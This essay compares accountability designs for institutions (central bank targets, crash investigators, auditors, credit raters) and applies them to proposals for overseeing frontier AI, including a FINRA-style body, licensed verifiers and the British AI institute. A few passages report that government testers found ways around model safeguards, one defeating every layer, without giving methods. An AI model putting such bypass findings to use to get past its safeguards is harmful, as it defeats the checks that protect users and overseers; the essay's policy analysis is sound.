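Many managers in New Zealand kept checklists of the items in their agreements, and some seemed to think that anything missing from the list was not their job. Schick observed that in other countries problems were neglected because managers were unsure of their responsibilities, while in New Zealand this could happen "because managers know precisely what they are responsible for".

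Schick had a separate objection to how the 1989 law held ministers responsible for outcomes. It treated outcomes as the government's own doing, which they often are not. He expected that politicians blamed for conditions they only partly controlled would define their goals too vaguely for anyone to measure progress. He wanted ministers to treat outcomes as signals. If more infants died, for example, ministers should find out why and respond, whether or not the government had caused the increase.

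New Zealand later revised the system. *Lessons from New Zealand's Better Public Services Reforms* (Orange, 2016) describes changes made between 2011 and 2015 to address poor outcomes on complex problems that crossed departmental boundaries. Contracts with individual departments had been better suited to services that one department could deliver alone.

### Why the United States has separate crash investigators

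American aviation divides responsibility for safety between two agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, certifies aircraft and can ground them. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot order anyone to make them.

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. In 1974 it passed a law making the board fully independent. An investigation may find that a crash happened partly because the regulator approved a faulty design or neglected an inspection, and investigators in the same department could come under pressure to leave this out. Congress concluded that no agency could investigate crashes properly unless it was completely separate from other agencies.

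The National Transportation Safety Board is responsible for finding the cause of an aviation accident and recommending a remedy. It can subpoena evidence, and courts cannot admit its conclusions about probable cause as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for deciding how to act on each recommendation it receives, manufacturers are responsible for their aircraft, and airlines are responsible for their flights.

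Two DC-10 airliner accidents illustrate a weakness of this arrangement. In June 1972 a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 over Ontario, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door, but instead of requiring them, the FAA let the manufacturer ask airlines to modify their aircraft voluntarily. In March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 lost its cargo door in the same way and crashed near Paris, killing all 346 people on board. The investigators had identified the danger, and their separate report made the regulator's failure easy to see afterwards, but they could not prevent the second accident.

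American law now requires the Department of Transportation to answer each recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) within 90 days and to give its reasons if it refuses. Like the NTSB, the British AI institute reports faults that it cannot order anyone to fix, but it lacks the NTSB's power to obtain evidence. Britain also has no AI regulator equivalent to the Federal Aviation Administration that would have to respond to the institute's findings.

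### Three designs for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Mark Thomas, a Harvard law graduate, proposed something similar for AI in April 2026, and Google did so in June. In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that industry would pay for. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported the same month that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had helped develop the plan.

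*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, filled in details that the other proposals had left open. Every American developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ calculations would have to obey the body's rules. The body's technical staff would draft the rules, and separate enforcement staff would audit how developers trained and monitored their models. A model would have to pass safety tests before the developer could deploy it, even internally.

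A government supervisor would approve the rules. It could also ask for a rule on a subject by a deadline and write its own if the industry body did not respond adequately. The industry body would handle lighter sanctions, such as extra testing, while the supervisor would concentrate on violations that called for a large fine or the suspension of a model. The supervisor could also punish the industry body for failing to enforce its rules. Thomas wanted to build this supervisor from the testing staff of the Commerce Department's AI centre.

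Independent members would outnumber industry members on the body's board by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups. FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry members. Thomas relied on the board for independence because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies. He admitted that Congress could in theory create an ordinary regulator with the same advantages, but doubted that it would let civil servants earn roughly $1 million a year, as AI engineers can.

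A second design has several private verifiers compete for work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) described an independent verification organisation as a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets specific criteria. The government would set the safety outcomes and grant the licences, verifiers would answer for the accuracy of their findings, and developers would have to correct the faults. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traced the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who calls it a "regulatory market", and to the policy writer Dean Ball. Supporters think that private verifiers understand the technology better than legislators do and that competition will keep their methods up to date.

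Fathom, a non-profit organisation that drafts model laws on verification, proposes that courts presume a verified company met a heightened standard of care unless the other side proves otherwise, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*. In a Fathom survey, 70 per cent of Americans considered verification organisations an important first step, but because Fathom advocates for these organisations, its survey is weak evidence of how much the public would trust them in practice.

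Kalkar and colleagues would limit a verifier's finding to one version of a system, used for a stated purpose under stated conditions. The same model might need a check when an employer uses it to screen job applicants but not when someone uses it to draft emails. A narrow finding is easier to defend than a general statement that a model is safe, but it leaves more uses for others to address.

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) responded to plans for a FINRA-style body by proposing a third design, which would separate three functions. One group, with no money from AI companies, would write the specifications that define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies would pay for infrastructure, the shared testing tools that make results comparable. Institutions with a record of serving the public interest would conduct the evaluations. Nguyen and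 colleagues suggested pairing RAND, a research organisation with expertise in national security, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

They also wanted companies to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. But they did not say which body could stop a release.

| | Supervised industry body | Licensed verifiers | Three separate functions |
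|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the standards | The industry body, with a government supervisor's approval | Government | A group funded without industry money |
| Tests the models | The body's own staff | Competing private organisations | Public-interest institutions, with shared tools |
| Can stop a release | The body, if a model fails its tests; the supervisor can suspend it later | Depends on the law | Not specified |
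| Pays | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Usually the developer | AI companies for tools; other funders for standards |
| Answers for the model | The developer | The developer | The developer |

### The developer's own responsibility

Under all of these designs, developers remain responsible for what they release. The British AI Safety Institute refused from the start to certify models as safe. On its first anniversary in November 2024, after evaluating 16 models, it wrote that AI companies were "ultimately responsible for the safety of their models". The statement separated responsibility for a test from responsibility for the product, so that a company could not present the institute's work as official approval.

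There are good reasons to leave this responsibility with developers. They know the most about their models and decide what to train and when to release it. They also earn the profits, so making them pay for harm gives them a reason to prevent it. But declaring them responsible changes little if nobody can stop a dangerous release or make them pay afterwards.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that different parties hold the abilities to build, check and stop AI systems, with no structure connecting them. Companies build the systems and make the decisions, while outside evaluators can warn them but not stop them. The paper proposes that each company name the person who made each consequential decision, record who challenged it beforehand, and say whether the company has ever used or tested its power to stop a system. An outsider could then see who had ignored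 a warning, although punishing that person would still require a contract or a law.

### What governments had adopted by December 2026

American states had moved furthest with private verification. Kalkar and colleagues listed these laws, all passed in 2026:

- Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028.
- Connecticut created a pilot programme under which the state can approve up to five verification organisations. Their approval can help a company in court but does not fully protect it from claims.
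- California set up a system for recognising verification organisations, without requiring any developer to use one. A second law requires AI auditors to register by 2029.
- Virginia ordered a study of whether such organisations would be useful.

The Illinois law is the only one of the four that requires developers to undergo a check. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require the largest developers to use a licensed verifier every six months, but it had not become law.

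The Trump administration's voluntary agreement with AI companies also divides the work of checking. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) listed its four layers: controls on training and deployment, an internal team that checks that the controls work, outside auditors, and a committee of the company's board that reviews the audits and enforces corrections. Six companies signed the one-page document in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that they had promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year and that the independent committee was due to meet by 31 January 2027. The agreement has no formal means of enforcement, and three of its four layers are inside the company.

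The FINRA model had not become law. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) still listed it among the ideas in circulation, but argued for a new expert agency instead. The plan to separate specifications, infrastructure and evaluation was also still a proposal.

### When the company under review pays the reviewer

AI Frontiers objected that under most of these laws and bills, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Nguyen and colleagues thought credit-rating agencies were the closest comparison.

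Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors paid for the ratings until the early 1970s, when the agencies began to charge the companies and banks that issued the debt. An issuer disappointed by one agency's rating could take its business to another. Financial rules also encouraged banks and pension funds to hold highly rated debt, so issuers had a strong reason to seek the top grade.

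Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks combined thousands of risky home loans into securities, and credit rating agencies rated many of them triple-A, the highest grade. The official US inquiry found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Banks, investors and regulators had each looked at these securities, but the banks relied on the agencies' approval, investors relied on the rating, and regulators wrote the ratings into their rules.

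The agencies' methods were also poor. Their models relied on data from years when house prices had mostly risen, and the agencies might have made many of the same mistakes even if investors had paid them.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers clearer evidence about payment. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues instead assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In results published in 2013, these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The factories then reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed. Smoke readings are also easier to recheck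 than assessments of an AI model's risks.

Proposals for AI verification include similar protections. Thomas proposes charging the providers of computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, so that no single developer could threaten the industry body's budget. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying verifiers from a common fund and letting a second verifier review disputed findings.

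Such changes can be hard to pass. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board choose which agency would give a new security its first rating. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never implemented it. AI developers have begun to choose their own evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic then partnered with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues reported that disputes over publishing the findings already threatened the evaluators' independence.

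### Gaps between separate bodies

Even with different funding, each body may leave a danger to someone else, which is the other main problem with divided responsibility. FINRA made this mistake with Allen Stanford, a Texas financier whose fraud of about $7 billion collapsed in 2009. An internal review that year found that FINRA had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Its staff did not pursue them properly, partly because they were unsure whether they had jurisdiction over the offshore deposits Stanford sold. The SEC also suspected Stanford for years before it took him to court.

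New Zealand had a comparable failure under its reformed system. In April 1995 a viewing platform built by the Department of Conservation collapsed at Cave Creek, killing 13 students and a department officer. No qualified engineer had approved the design. A commission of inquiry blamed a systemic failure in an underfunded department rather than one individual. The minister did not give up the post until May 1996. The department had built the platform and the minister was supposed to answer for outcomes, but dividing responsibility this way did not lead the minister or a senior manager to accept the blame promptly.

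A second checker can make a system less safe. Suppose one body working alone would miss 20 per cent of dangerous faults. If a second, equally careful body checks independently, both will miss only 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). But if each relaxes because it expects the other to find the problem, and so misses half the faults, together they will miss 25 per cent (0.5 × 0.5), which is more than the single body would miss, and they will cost more to run.

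Gaps can also open while legislators replace one system with another. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) examined a plan OpenAI published in June. It would replace state AI laws with a federal system in which the Commerce Department's AI centre tested models and private assessors audited the companies. The tests, definitions and private assessors the plan depended on did not yet exist, so Congress could cancel the state laws before anyone was ready to take over. Even once the federal system was running, a developer could release its model if the centre missed its deadline. Khan pointed out that with only about five leading developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

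Legislators can reduce these gaps by giving one body a duty to respond to another. The 90-day rule in aviation requires a named official to accept or reject each recommendation. Thomas's supervisor could act directly against a developer if the industry body did nothing. Some overlap is useful because a strict division would prevent one body from stepping in when another failed.

### Making insurers carry the risk

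AI Frontiers proposed that governments require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer has to pay claims if a model causes harm, whereas a verifier collects its fee either way. The insurer therefore has its own reason to investigate the risks, charge dangerous developers more and insist on precautions.

Insurers may also have better incentives than developers. The Institute for Law & AI gave the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house protects the neighbours as well as its owner, but the owner has no financial reason to consider their benefit. Suppose the improvement costs £1,000 and would save the owner £600 and the neighbours £800 in expected damage. The owner would not pay for it, but a company that insured the whole street would save £1,400 in claims, so it could afford to pay. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly pay for safety research that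 no single company would fund.

Insurers have shown little enthusiasm for this role. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes made by AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explained that insurers often cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop a good way to verify their customers' precautions. If the law required AI developers to have insurance and no company would sell it, developers would have to stop work or persuade the government to insure them.

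Supporters of private verification can reply that insurers need someone to collect this information. Verifiers would inspect the models and safeguards, and insurers could use the results to set their prices. Supporters also expect competition to improve the verifiers' methods, and a government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that approved unsafe models. Experience with rating agencies suggests that competition helps only if the developer cannot shop for the most generous verifier. An insurer could choose and pay the verifier instead, so the verifier would work for the company that loses money if the check is wrong.

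This would still leave the largest disasters uncovered. An insurer cannot pay out more than it has, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. The United States has required operators of nuclear power stations to carry liability insurance since 1957, but it has never relied on insurers alone to keep reactors safe; a public regulator also licenses and inspects them.

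## The case for declaring limits and explaining misses

If legislators will not narrow an institution's goal, give it more powers or share its work with other bodies, the institution is left with a goal it only partly controls. Issing advised central banks to announce what they cannot achieve as well as what they can. Some governments have gone further and made their central banks explain each failure in public.

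The reputation model of Dewatripont and colleagues gives one reason to expect this to help. In that model, an extra point in the result raises outsiders' estimate of an official's talent by *V* / (*V* + *N*), where *V* is the variance of talent and *N* that of luck. Suppose outsiders can measure some of the luck, such as a jump in the oil price, and subtract it from the result. If *U* is the variance of the luck they still cannot measure, the fraction becomes

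*V* / (*V* + *U*)

If talent and luck contribute equally to the variance in results, and outsiders can measure and subtract half of the variance due to luck, talent's share of what remains rises from one-half to two-thirds. The official then has more reason to work hard and less reason to fear an oil shock. But outsiders have to trust the measurement, which often comes from the institution they are judging.

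### New Zealand's list of shocks

New Zealand tried to settle in advance what would excuse a missed inflation target. The minister of finance and Don Brash, the central bank's governor, signed the first Policy Targets Agreement on 2 March 1990, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *Policy Targets Agreement* (1990). Under the terms printed in the New Zealand Gazette's *Education and Finance Notices* (1990), Brash had to bring annual inflation to between 0 and 2 per cent by December 1992 and keep it there until his term ended in August 1993. The minister could seek to remove a governor who failed to meet the targets, so Brash had a personal interest in what counted as an excuse.

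Four kinds of event allowed the two sides to renegotiate the target:

- a change in the goods and services tax, or a change in other indirect taxes that moved the price level by at least half a percentage point within a year;
- a significant change in the price of the country's exports or imports;
- another crisis, such as a natural disaster or a disease that killed much of the country's livestock;
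- a difference of at least half a point between the official inflation rate and a second measure that treated housing costs differently.

After a tax change or a shock, the bank had to give the minister a written estimate of the direct effect on prices. The two sides would then set a new target within 30 days.

The agreement excused the bank only for the direct effect. If a higher sales tax added 1.5 per cent to prices, the new target would allow for that rise. But if workers then won higher wages to compensate, and businesses raised prices again to pay them, the bank would have to bring that second round of inflation under control. The minister and Brash also ruled out increases in wages or profit margins as grounds for renegotiation. They separated what the bank could not prevent, such as an earthquake, from what it could influence.

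The weak point was that the bank itself estimated how much of a miss to attribute to shocks. The agreement required that reputable outsiders be able to verify the bank's calculation of the alternative housing measure, but not its estimates of shocks. The two sides could also agree to change the target at any time. After an election in late 1990, the new government and Brash postponed the deadline by a year.

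Later agreements relied less on renegotiation. In 1997 the government and the bank still listed the main shocks, but as reasons to expect inflation outside a wider range of 0 to 3 per cent. The bank would be "fully accountable" for how it handled their effect on prices (New Zealand Gazette, 1997). The 2002 agreement, published in Scoop's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement*, set a target of 1 to 3 per cent "on average over the medium term". An average allows for temporary shocks without a formal excuse, but it makes a miss harder to identify because nobody has said when the medium term ends.

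The bank mostly hit its targets, although Te Ara's *Legislating for independence* notes that inflation had already fallen below 5 per cent before the new system began. When inflation went slightly above 2 per cent in the mid-1990s, Brash kept his job. The record shows that a central bank can have a list of agreed excuses without using it to escape its target. It is weaker evidence of how a bank would act in a very large shock, because New Zealand had none in those years comparable to the energy crisis of 2022.

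### The Bank of England's open letters

In Britain, the governor of the Bank of England has to explain a miss after it happens. The Treasury has required open letters since 1997, according to HM Treasury's *HMT open letters between the Governor of the Bank of England*, but inflation did not move far enough from the target to require one until 2007. The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still more than one point away. The letter has to cover the causes, the remedy, and the trade-off the Monetary Policy Committee has made between inflation and output. The committee could usually bring inflation down faster by causing a deeper recession, so it has to explain why it chose a slower return.

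The letter of 16 June 2022 shows how this works when the miss is large. Bailey (2022) told Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, that inflation had reached 9.0 per cent in April, seven points above the target. He attributed most of the overshoot to global energy and goods prices, which had risen during the recovery from the pandemic and again after Russia invaded Ukraine. Energy and core goods (which exclude food) accounted for around 80 per cent of it.

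That share is about 5.6 of the seven points. The other 1.4 points alone would have put inflation at about 3.4 per cent, still high enough to require a letter. The 80 per cent describes which products had become more expensive, not who or what was responsible. Bailey acknowledged that goods prices were rising faster in Britain than in the euro area or the United States, and that a shortage of workers and British firms' pricing decisions had also contributed to inflation. Expensive energy also raises the cost of providing services, such as restaurant meals. Domestic causes could therefore have accounted for more or less than 20 per cent of the seven points.

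Bailey was most direct about limits when he discussed living standards. Britain imports more energy and goods than it exports, so higher world prices make most households poorer. He wrote that this was "something monetary policy is unable to prevent". The committee's job was to bring inflation back to 2 per cent while the country adjusted, without causing unnecessary swings in output.

The committee raised Bank Rate for the fifth meeting in a row, by a quarter of a point to 1.25 per cent. Bailey promised that the committee would "if necessary act forcefully" if inflation became more persistent. He expected inflation to rise slightly above 11 per cent in October, then fall to a little above 2 per cent in two years.

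Inflation peaked at 11.1 per cent in October 2022 and returned to 2.0 per cent in May 2024, so the forecast was close. But by then the committee had raised Bank Rate to 5.25 per cent, about twice the peak that financial markets expected when the Bank made the forecast. Because Bailey had published his expectations, anyone could later check that he was right about where inflation would go but much less accurate about the interest rates needed to bring it down.

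Some critics rejected the explanation at once. Redwood (2022), in *The Bank of England writes another letter*, blamed the inflation mainly on the previous year's economic policies and asked why China and Japan, which also import large amounts of fuel, had inflation of around 2 per cent. Bailey had instead pointed to inflation of 8.1 per cent in the euro area and 8.6 per cent in the United States. Neither comparison is decisive. The euro area and the United States had also kept interest rates very low during the pandemic, so similar policy mistakes, as well as bad luck, could have raised inflation in all three economies.

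The letters can also lose force when repeated. Sunak noted in his reply that this was the fourth exchange in a row (HM Treasury, *CPI Inflation*, 2022). In September the Bank of England (2022) again attributed the overshoot mainly to global energy and goods. In another letter the following June, the Bank of England (2023) attributed about two points of the overshoot to food, whose price had risen around the world. Each explanation may have been correct, but a household that hears of a global cause every three months could reasonably start to treat it as an excuse. One reader of Redwood's blog suggested that the governor should resign instead of writing a third explanation.

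A letter explaining a missed target is more convincing when it includes causes that do not excuse the writer. In April 2026, when a war was disrupting oil and gas shipments, Bailey (2026) had an obvious outside cause for inflation of 3.3 per cent. He reported that energy had directly contributed only 0.3 percentage points and that services inflation of 4.5 per cent, which depends more on conditions in Britain, had also contributed materially. Without energy's direct effect, inflation would still have been about 3 per cent, roughly one point above the target.

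The governor of the Bank of England sends a copy of the open letter to the chair of the Commons Treasury Committee, whose members can question him about it. Economists and journalists can compare the letter with published statistics. It therefore works best for people who already follow the subject. Auditing offers better evidence on whether stating limits changes what everyone else believes.

### What the public expects of auditors

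An external auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are true and fair. In the nineteenth century, companies hired auditors for almost complete protection against fraud. As companies grew, checking every transaction became impractical. By the 1930s auditors were instead judging whether the accounts were fair overall, but many people still expected them to catch fraud.

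In 1987, the accountant David Tweedie said that the public wanted three things from an audit: a burglar alarm against fraud, a radar station to warn of insolvency and a safety net for general reassurance. *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1997) cited his list among the evidence that people misunderstood the basic purpose of an audit.

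The accounting researcher Brenda Porter thought that misunderstanding was only part of the problem. In 1989 she surveyed auditors and other groups in New Zealand, including members of the public, about a list of possible duties. She wanted to know whether people thought auditors already had each duty, how well auditors performed it and whether they ought to have it. From the answers, she divided the difference between what society expected and what it thought auditors delivered into three parts:

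- *Deficient performance* means that auditors appear to do an existing duty badly.
- *Deficient standards* means that people expect a duty auditors could reasonably perform, but the law and professional rules do not require it.
- *Unreasonable expectations* are demands that auditors could not meet at an acceptable cost, such as a guarantee that a company is financially sound.

In a study published in 1993, Porter estimated how much each duty contributed to the gap and totalled the contributions by cause. Deficient standards accounted for half of the gap, unreasonable expectations for 34 per cent and deficient performance for 16 per cent. A perfectly effective disclaimer would therefore have removed only about a third of the gap, and closing the rest would have required new duties or better audits.

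She and other researchers repeated the work. ICAS's *Audit expectation*, a report on surveys from 1999, compared Britain with New Zealand and again measured how far auditors were failing to meet society's expectations. *Audit expectation-performance gap revisited* (Porter, Ó hÓgartaigh and Baskerville, 2012) followed changes in the two countries up to 2008. In 2019 the accountancy body ACCA was still trying to understand the gap, and surveyed 11,000 members of the public for *Closing the expectation gap in audit*.

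A more recent study in Sri Lanka used an updated version of Porter's method. For *Whether the audit expectation-performance gap is expanding amid changes in audit landscape*, Kumari and Ajward collected 1,025 usable questionnaires from auditors, company officers, shareholders, students and others. The questionnaire listed 49 duties. If respondents said that auditors had a duty, they rated how well auditors performed it, from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

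| Part of the gap | Porter, New Zealand, 1989 | Kumari and Ajward, Sri Lanka, published 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient standards | 50% | More than half |
| Unreasonable expectations | 34% | 19% |
| Deficient performance | 16% | 25% |

The surveys took place in different countries with different lists of duties, so the fall from 34 to 19 per cent does not show that people have become more reasonable. Kumari and Ajward also decided beforehand which duties belonged in each part of the gap. If they had listed more unreasonable duties, their share of the gap might have been larger. In both studies, the largest part of the gap comes from duties that auditors could take on but that nobody requires of them.

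Auditors have tended to blame the expectation gap on the public's misunderstanding. Quick distinguishes defensive responses to the gap from constructive ones. A profession that wants to defend its present role will prefer to explain it better, while critics want the role to change. The accounting researcher Prem Sikka and his colleagues argued in 1992 that education was the profession's way of narrowing the gap on its own terms. A Canadian accountancy body had found in 1988 that the public knew little about what auditors did, but that most of the public's expectations were reasonable and achievable.

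Education can reduce the part of the gap that comes from ignorance. Pierce and Kilcommins gave business students in Dublin a series of true and false statements about auditors' duties, independence, legal liability and reports. They collected 428 questionnaires at the start of the academic year and 390 near the end. Students who had taken an auditing course understood all four subjects significantly better in the second survey. The other groups did not improve in the same way.

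This is encouraging but limited evidence for disclaimers. The third-year students had chosen whether to study auditing, so those who took it may have been more interested in it. One of the researchers taught the course. More importantly, the students received many hours of teaching, while someone who glances at an audit report sees a few paragraphs. The study also measured whether students knew what auditors were required to do, and a student could learn that auditors do not have to detect every fraud but still think they should.

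The distinction between those two beliefs helps explain why the gap has lasted. A statement of limits can correct a mistake about an institution's duties, but it gives people no reason to stop wanting protection that falls outside those duties. Each time a company collapses soon after its auditor approved the accounts, more people ask for that protection. Kumari and Ajward noted that new rules can also raise expectations before auditors have adapted to them.

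### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

In 2009 an Italian official did the opposite of declaring limits. Small earthquakes had shaken the city of L'Aquila for months, and a local technician was alarming residents by predicting a larger one. Guido Bertolaso, the head of the national Civil Protection Department, arranged for leading scientists to meet in the city on 31 March. In a phone call that police recorded, he described the meeting to a regional official as a media operation to reassure the public.

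According to the minutes, the scientists were fairly careful. Enzo Boschi, who led Italy's geophysics institute, thought a large earthquake was unlikely in the near future but said that nobody could rule one out. Shortly before the meeting, however, Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, had told the public in a television interview that the scientific community saw no danger because the small tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that everyone relax with a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a local Montepulciano. Seismologists do not accept that small tremors make a large one less likely by releasing energy.

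A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck early on 6 April and killed more than 300 people. Many families in the area customarily went outside after a tremor. Relatives of some victims later testified that the official reassurance had persuaded them to stay indoors that night, despite two noticeable shocks a few hours earlier.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers, including Boschi, of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The prosecutors had accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving residents false reassurance. Many scientists abroad nevertheless protested that Italy was punishing researchers for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year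 term. Italy's highest court confirmed the decision a year later.

The appeals therefore placed criminal responsibility on the official who had reassured the public, not on the experts whose authority he had used. Reaching that result took six and a half years. The day after the first verdict, the physicist Luciano Maiani, who by then led the commission on major risks, resigned, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. Experts who fear prison for how an official uses their advice may stop giving it or warn of danger every time.

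The testimony about why people stayed indoors came after the disaster, when grief and imperfect memory could have affected it, so it cannot show how many lives a more careful statement would have saved. But Boschi's caveat in the minutes did not help residents who had heard only the television interview. An institution can state its limits accurately, and the public may still hear only a less careful statement from someone with a larger audience.

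### How others use the British institute's tests

The British AI institute faces this problem when other people describe its work. Its founding paper ruled out calling any system safe, and the directors' letter of November 2026 warned the prime minister about the weaknesses of existing safety techniques. But most people hear about the institute from ministers, AI companies or the news.

The government's reply to warnings about AI in September 2026 is a good example. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had written that he thought there was a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. His colleague Jacob Coxon had resigned, accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives". LBC reported these warnings alongside the reply from a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who cited the institute's test of GPT-6 Astra before its release.

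The spokesperson did not say what the test had found. The institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had examined, according to a *New York Times* report in The Indian Express, so it most likely found problems in Astra too. The test was reassuring only if OpenAI fixed them, and the spokesperson did not say whether it had. A test of one company's model also could not answer a fear about where the whole industry was heading. The spokesperson did add that no country could tackle the risks alone and promised further testing. The reply was incomplete, but it did not claim that the model was safe.

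A similar thing happened with the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found that safeguards took longer to break but that none of them held. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, gave the first finding, and the article reported the second further down. Narayan, the AI minister, emphasised robust protections and said the report would help Britain to benefit from AI while "keeping trust and safety front and centre". None of this was false, but a reader who saw only the headline or the minister's statement would have had no reason to think that a determined attacker could still get past the safeguards on every model the institute had tested.

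Developers have sometimes been more candid. A system card is a document a company publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and known risks. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 card, released in August 2025, that the British institute had found several ways around the model's safeguards. One of them got past every layer of protection, and the company was still fixing it. Readers of this card and of the later documents on Mythos learn that a government tester found faults in the model, which is more useful than learning only that a test took place.

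The company still writes the card, so it can decide how much of the institute's work to describe and can present each fault as a problem it has solved. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of simulated attackers, told the *New York Times* that developers try to fix what his team finds and then report back. Customers may reasonably see this as a sign of a careful company. They could also take the institute's name as a kind of approval, and its founders had tried to prevent its work from being used that way.

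Press reports vary in what they tell readers about the institute's limits. The *New York Times* article compared its staff to weapons inspectors, who usually work under a treaty. It also explained that the institute cannot regulate companies, does not receive information about how they train their leading models, and keeps much of its research private. Someone who read the whole article would have a fairly accurate idea of what the institute can do. Without a survey like Porter's, nobody knows how many people have that understanding, or how many believe that the institute approves AI models before the public can use them.

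### Labelling early results as provisional

Nguyen and colleagues, in their advice on designing an American standards body for AI, recommend that it state plainly that its early evaluations carry "only provisional confidence", because they think the science of testing AI is too immature to support anything stronger. They would also have the body certify a developer's safety processes and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one model on one date can become outdated as soon as the developer changes the model. The body would regularly revise its methods as the science improved.

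They also propose deciding in advance who sees what. The public would get unclassified ratings, the developer would get confidential findings, and governments would keep details of dangerous capabilities secret. The public would have something to read regularly, but a rating is easy to quote without its label. People who have trusted credit ratings or audit opinions might trust a good AI rating the same way, regardless of its label.

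A new AI body has an advantage over auditors, who spent the twentieth century explaining that they no longer offered a protection their profession had once promised. The British institute never promised to certify models, so it has less to retract. It also has few important intermediaries, mainly ministers and a handful of companies. If they agreed to state a test's main result and limits whenever they mentioned the test, the public would hear both without reading a technical report.

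The institute and its minister could also follow New Zealand's example and agree, before any accident, on which excuses would be acceptable. The institute could reasonably decline responsibility for a model that a developer had withheld from testing or altered afterwards, or for a danger outside the subjects it had examined. It would have to explain itself if a model caused serious harm through a fault that its testers had looked for and missed. AI has no monthly figure that could trigger such an explanation, so the agreement would need to define which incidents are serious enough to require one. The institute would also have to publish enough about each test for outsiders to check its account, or at least show the full results to a parliamentary committee in private.

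A written agreement would still not settle who explains a miss. Bailey signs the Bank of England's letters, and the Chancellor replies separately, so the public can tell the institution's explanation from the government's. But the AI institute is part of a government department, and a minister who has just cited one of its tests as reassurance has little reason to let it publish a letter about what the test missed.

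## Whether overburdening costs an institution its reputation and independence

All four answers assume that asking too much of an institution damages it. Issing expected overburdened central banks to lose reputation and independence, and Dewatripont and colleagues predicted that officials with several missions would put in less effort. There is good evidence that bad outcomes hurt an institution's reputation, but weaker evidence that extra tasks cause the damage. Politicians have also attacked independent bodies for reasons largely unrelated to their workload.

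### Public opinion of central banks

Every quarter, pollsters ask people in Britain whether they are satisfied with how the Bank of England uses interest rates to control inflation. The Bank subtracts the percentage dissatisfied from the percentage satisfied. This balance was +25 in February 2021, before inflation took off, and still +18 that August (Bank of England, 2021). By August 2023 it had fallen to −21, a record low according to FXStreet's *BoE Survey* (2023).

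The balance has recovered only partly since then. Mehta (2024), in *BoE Survey*, reported +4 for August 2024, and the Bank of England (2025) reported +6 for May 2025 and +2 for August. It slipped to −1 in November, according to Alliance News' *Consumers expect UK inflation rate to slow in 2026* (2025). The Bank of England (2026) reported +2 for February 2026 and −2 for May, after war had disrupted energy supplies.

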